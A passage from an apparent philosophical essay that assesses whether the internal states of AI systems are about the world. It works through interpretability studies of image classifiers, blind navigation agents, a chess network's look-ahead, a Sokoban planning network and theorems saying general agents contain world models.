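A model may answer a test question correctly by using information in the prompt rather than the internal state the experimenter means to test. If a question about the island's local time mentions its new position, a correct answer shows only that the model can read the prompt. Written reasoning has a similar effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems held up much better if it could write out the steps, because the text held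 some of the intermediate results. That may count as integration in the whole system, but it isn't a property of the state under study.

A state's wide use also does not show whether it is about the world or about text. The answers about China would change in the same way if the swapped state were about how people use the word "China". The lens selects directions by the words they lead a model to output, but this does not make the directions about words, just as our thoughts about snakes are not about the word "snake" merely because we can say it.

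Implanted facts allow a sharper test. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of documents that an island lies 300 kilometres further west than it does. The experimenter then tells it that one novelist invented the position and everyone else copied her. This is strong evidence that the island isn't there, but no evidence against the claim that the documents put it there. If an internal state represents the island's position, it should therefore weaken, and the model should rely less on the false position when answering questions about ports and voyages. Its answers about what the documents say should stay the same. If the state didn't weaken, it would probably represent what the documents say, however many tasks relied on it. If it did weaken, it could still represent what well-informed people believe, since they would also change their minds on hearing the news.

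## Applying the criteria to vision, navigation and game-playing systems

A text-only model learns about an island from what people have written about it, whereas a camera receives light from the island itself, and a wall there stops a robot regardless of what anyone believes about the wall. Seeing and acting therefore connect a system to the world without relying on human descriptions. They don't settle whether the system's states are about objects or about sensor readings, or whether anything integrates those states.

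### Image classifiers and constancy

An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and gives a probability to each of a set of labels, such as "elephant" or "kettle". A good one gives the same label to an elephant in sun and shade, near and far. This resembles constancy, but the network could give the same label at every distance either by ignoring size or by working out the animal's real height from its distance and its height in the image. Only the second is size constancy. To find it, an investigator has to look for a state that stays the same for animals of one real height at any distance and differs for animals of another height.

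Classifiers also don't always ignore changes they should, such as changes in an object's position or pose. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, seem designed to recognise an object wherever it appears. Valerio Biscione and Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2021 that they don't do this automatically, although they can learn to. Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool image classifiers.

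In the best-known study of what image classifiers respond to, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in 2019 in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always called this a cat, while a standard network usually classified it by the skin texture.

| Viewer | Choices that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs | 22% |
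| ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in random styles | 81% |
| ViT-22B, a much larger Google model from 2023 | 87% |

Repainting removes the usual link between texture and label, so the third row suggests that the preference for texture comes largely from the training images. The percentages count only answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network is shown cat shapes with elephant texture and answers "cat" 30 times, "elephant" 10 times and something else 60 times, it scores 75 per cent, so a high score doesn't show that a network is good at recognising shapes.

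A network that relies on texture may still be tracking something in the world, since an elephant's skin is as much a part of the world as its outline. But it may instead be tracking only the pattern the skin makes in the image. Suppose wrinkles 2 centimetres apart appear 4 pixels apart in a photograph taken from 5 metres. From 10 metres they appear 2 pixels apart, and so do creases 1 centimetre apart in a leather sofa 5 metres away. A state that tracks the image pattern will group the distant elephant with the sofa, while one that tracks the skin will group it with the nearer elephant.

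The preference for texture matters more to whether an explanation needs content. If a short description of the texture in the image predicts nearly all of a network's "elephant" answers, an investigator can classify the state by its proximal causes without assigning it content. This is less likely to work for a network that usually follows shape, because an elephant's outline changes with its pose.

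### What the dispute about human vision settles

Many researchers have described deep networks as the best models of human vision because the networks classify photographs well and predict people's errors and brain activity. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object that these predictions don't reveal which image features they depend on, so a network and a brain could respond alike to a set of photographs for different reasons. They add that the networks explain almost none of the results from psychological experiments, in which researchers change one feature at a time to test a hypothesis.

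Many commentators accepted that current networks did poorly on those experiments but expected more lifelike training images and tasks to help. Some pointed to progress, including Felix Wichmann and colleagues, who noted that a model trained on four billion images did much better on tests of behaviour. Others considered the ability to process photographs a minimum requirement and complained that the psychologists' preferred models lacked it.

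In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues respond that they do not want researchers to abandon deep networks. They argue that a model of human vision should explain experimental findings, whether or not it can take a photograph as input. Their example is JIM, an older model that recognises only simple line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. They also report that current networks fail to represent objects by their parts and the relations between them, even when explicitly trained to do so.

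If they are right, the networks are poor models of people, but it doesn't follow that the networks' states lack distal content. A bat doesn't perceive a moth as a person does, yet it may still represent the moth. But the criticism of uncontrolled tests also applies here. A state that responds to elephants in ordinary photographs might be responding to skin, grass or the usual height of the camera, and we can tell which only by using images in which these features vary separately.

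A plain image classifier does badly on integration, whatever it responds to, because its state serves one task and only the image can change it. Someone who knows that the photograph shows a toy shop cannot give the network this information. A model that also accepts text could receive it in a caption, and an investigator could then check whether the caption changes the state for the elephant's size or only the model's written output.

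### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained networks to walk through simulated copies of real houses without vision, hearing or touch. At each step, an agent received its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the position of its goal. It could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. The agents were tested in houses that were not used in training.

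In an open field, the agent could find its way by subtracting its current position from the goal's, the same kind of subtraction as in the ant's homing vector. It doesn't even have to add up its steps, because the simulator reports its position. Walls make the task harder, so Wijmans and colleagues compared the agent with a rule-based one that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They gave this second agent the better direction to turn, left or right.

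| Navigator | Reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| Wall-following rule with advice on turning | 100% | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

Path efficiency compares the shortest possible path with the path taken, and runs from zero for a failure to 100 for a perfect route. The blind agent is much more efficient than the rule of heading for the goal and following walls, so it must be doing more than that. Its success fell almost to zero when the experimenters let it use only its latest observation. Its performance kept improving as they let it use more past steps, up to about 1,000, or 89 metres of walking.

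The agent's memory contains information about collisions. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can tell that it has hit something if it tries to go forward and its position changes less than usual. A linear probe on its memory was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe using ten of the memory's 3,072 units reached 96 per cent.

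### Transplanting a memory

To find out whether the memory held anything like a map, Wijmans and colleagues let one blind agent walk from a start to a goal, copied its final memory into a second blind agent, and had the second agent make the same journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. Second agents given an empty memory, or the memory of an untrained network taken along the same path, are a better comparison, and agents with the real memory scored 13 points higher than both. The real memory also helped about as much on the journey back, which a stored list of the outward turns would not readily explain.

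The second agent left out detours that the first had made. In a sample of 216 journeys, 62 per cent of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop out and back, averaging about 8 metres in length. The second agent also crossed some ground that the first had not. On journeys where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 55 centimetres on the way back. These are modest shortcuts, such as crossing a room diagonally instead of going round two sides.

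The experimenters trained the second agent to use these memories, so, like a powerful probe, it might have learned to work out a route from information that the first agent never used in that way. The transplant therefore shows that the memory contains enough information to plan a better route, but not that the first agent plans with a map.

A decoder that drew floor plans from the memory has the same limitation. The free space it drew overlapped the true free space by 32.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent with memories from an untrained network. Overlap here is the area the two share divided by the total area the two cover. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, making a corridor. The decoder had been trained on many houses, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that what it had learned about typical layouts contributed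 to these additions.

A direct test of use would edit the remembered position of a doorway and see whether the first agent walked to the new place. If it did, there would be a good case that the memory is about the layout and not about a series of blocked movements, because training rewarded the agent according to the layout. Leaving aside the bonus for arrival, the reward for each step was

$$r = \text{reduction in shortest walkable distance} - 0.001$$

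An agent that entered a dead end next to its goal would get closer in a straight line but further away along the shortest open path, so it would lose reward. The walls affect this reward without any human description or label in between, so on Shea's account the agent's success depends directly on where the walls are, although the walls are simulated.

Knoll would probably still see no need to attribute content to the agent's memory. The agent has a short, fixed list of inputs, and a decoder trained on memories from some houses works on memories from others, which suggests that the memory uses the same code across houses. An investigator could describe that code and its effect on the agent's turns without mentioning rooms. The memory also isn't open to new kinds of evidence. It starts empty on every journey, and the smell of a kitchen or a note on the door could not affect it.

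An agent with better senses doesn't necessarily form a better map. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be decoded from agents with a depth camera, and they suggest that sight makes easier solutions available. For example, an agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember where it is.

### A chess network's next move but one

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Several groups have studied the network without the search. It takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move. Since the network is given the board, which Othello-GPT had to work out from a list of moves, researchers have looked for content that goes beyond the input in the form of internal states about positions that have not yet arisen.

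Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has separate activations for each square, so the researchers could replace those for one square with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of White's second move, here h4, lowered the odds of the right first move enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Replacing the activations for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, typically had a much smaller effect, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

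A simple probe trained to name the player's second move from the network's activations was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends these results to later moves, up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, and reports evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, and the effects vary with the type of puzzle.

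A state about a future move could be a prediction or an intention. If Black declines to take the knight, a prediction that the rook will go to h4 is false, while an intention to move it there lapses. The network works out each move from the current position alone, so it has no stored intention to act on later. That favours reading the state as a prediction about how the game would go.

A network can represent the correct move internally and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted each layer's activations into a choice of move, and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer produced the solution but the final output did not. Look-ahead was still present in these cases, and disrupting it made the correct move even less likely. But later layers shifted the output towards safer play, and many of the solutions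 began by giving up a piece. When the researchers altered the activations to counter this shift, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

The network also has an output that estimates who will win. When Sandmann and colleagues gave it the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen, it rated the correct one higher in 97 per cent of these lost puzzles. The information that would have corrected the choice was available to the network one move later, but it did not determine the choice. The network plays extremely well, but it is poorly integrated in this respect. Only an examination of its internal states could reveal this, because the wrong move alone looks like a failure to find the solution.

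### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

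The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board itself. Their combined predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes improved when the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent were using those steps to work them out.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At each step they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and at first they also added a direction pointing along the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then completed the level by the long route. The table compares these patterns with random ones of similar size.

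| Layer edited | Agent's route (learned / random) | Box's route (learned / random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The best evidence comes from the box's route in layer 3, where the random patterns almost never worked. Unlike the chess network, this one carries activations from step to step, so its routes are better candidates for intentions. They guide later moves, and an unexpected obstacle would stop the agent from carrying them out.

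Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent changes its route when walls appear or disappear during a game. This is revision in response to evidence, but only evidence that can be expressed in the fixed code through which the agent sees every wall, box and target.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network finds its routes. Particular groups of activations store future moves, and the weights between them encode how each move changes a position, so activity spreads along a possible route. When the route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. This comes close to a complete description by computational role. Someone with such a description could predict the agent's moves without saying that any state was about a box, and Knoll's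 procedure would end there. The description doesn't count against the states being about boxes, since the weights match how boxes move in the game and the agent succeeds because of that match.

### What competence guarantees

These studies each examined one network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment. By a world model they mean a set of estimates *P̂* of the probability *P* that an action in one state will lead to another. The theorem makes these assumptions:

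- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* successive steps, including goals that offer alternatives, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible.

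The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a latch opens on 70 per cent of pushes and closes again after each one. We ask the agent to push it ten times, but first to raise one arm to choose its bet. The left arm wins if the latch opens at most *k* times, and the right arm wins if it opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, the left arm wins 35 per cent of the time, so a perfect agent raises its right. When *k* is 7, the left arm wins 62 per cent of the time, so the agent switches to it. From the switch at 7 out of 10, we can estimate the latch's probability of opening as 0.7 without watching the latch.

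More pushes give a finer estimate, and the theorem limits the error for imperfect agents:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When *δ* is 0.1, the error for the latch is at most about 0.07 if *n* is 101, and at most about 0.02 if *n* is 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that no such model can be recovered from an agent that only has to get the next step right.

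*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that sometimes act at random, provided *δ* is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly see. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original result requires.

The result still doesn't apply straightforwardly to the systems above. The chess network has only one goal, to win. The blind navigator has many possible destinations but only has to reach one at a time, and when *n* is 1 the formula gives no limit on the error.

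### Why a recoverable model may not be an integrated one

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, meaning its pattern of choices, and not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that was just an enormous table, listing the best action for every history and goal, would meet every condition of the theorem, and the bets about the latch would yield the figure of 0.7. But the table would have no entry for the latch's probability. The experimenter gets the figure by comparing the agent's answers to many separate bets.

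Changing one entry in the table changes the agent's answer to one bet and no others. If the latch rusts and opens on only 30 per cent of pushes, the table still gives the old answers. The theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, because it assumes fixed probabilities, under which the agent never has to revise anything. The table therefore encodes an accurate model but has no state that many tasks use or that evidence can correct.

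A real network couldn't store such a table, and training might well favour a single state for the latch because it takes up less room. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same argument from economy for language models. The argument is plausible, but it adds a premise that isn't part of the theorem. An investigator could test this premise by finding a candidate state, changing it from 0.7 to 0.3, and checking whether the agent's choices change in every task that involves the latch.

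Richens and colleagues argue that testing for a world model by intervening on an agent's states risks circularity, because expecting the agent to act sensibly afterwards already assumes that it has a causal model of the world. The objection would succeed if experimenters assumed that the agent would respond coherently, but Bush and colleagues measured how often it did, and their edits could have failed.

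The theorem also concerns only the extracted model's accuracy, while a representation must be capable of being wrong. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that allows for this, in which the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model. One could then infer from the bets that an agent took the latch to open on 30 per cent of pushes when the true figure was 70. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

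### Learned video and robot simulators

Engineers also use "world model" for other things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, models that predict how an environment changes, and systems that predict future observations and actions together. These models predict the world explicitly, so nobody needs to extract their predictions with bets, but which internal states produce the predictions is uncertain. Lifelike video doesn't settle that, because a generator might continue familiar patterns of pixels without keeping track of any object.

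A ball that rolls behind a screen would make a good test, because no pixel shows where the ball is while it is hidden. An investigator could make several videos in which balls of different colours, under different lighting, reach the same hidden place at the same speed, and look for an internal state that the model has in all of them. Changing the ball's position in that state should make the ball reappear earlier or later, with its colour unchanged. If the same model also controlled a robot arm, the edit should change where the arm reached for the ball. If the sound of the ball hitting a hidden wall could then correct the edited state, the model would have a state about an object that more than one sense can revise. Neither the blind navigator nor the Sokoban player has been shown to have such a state.
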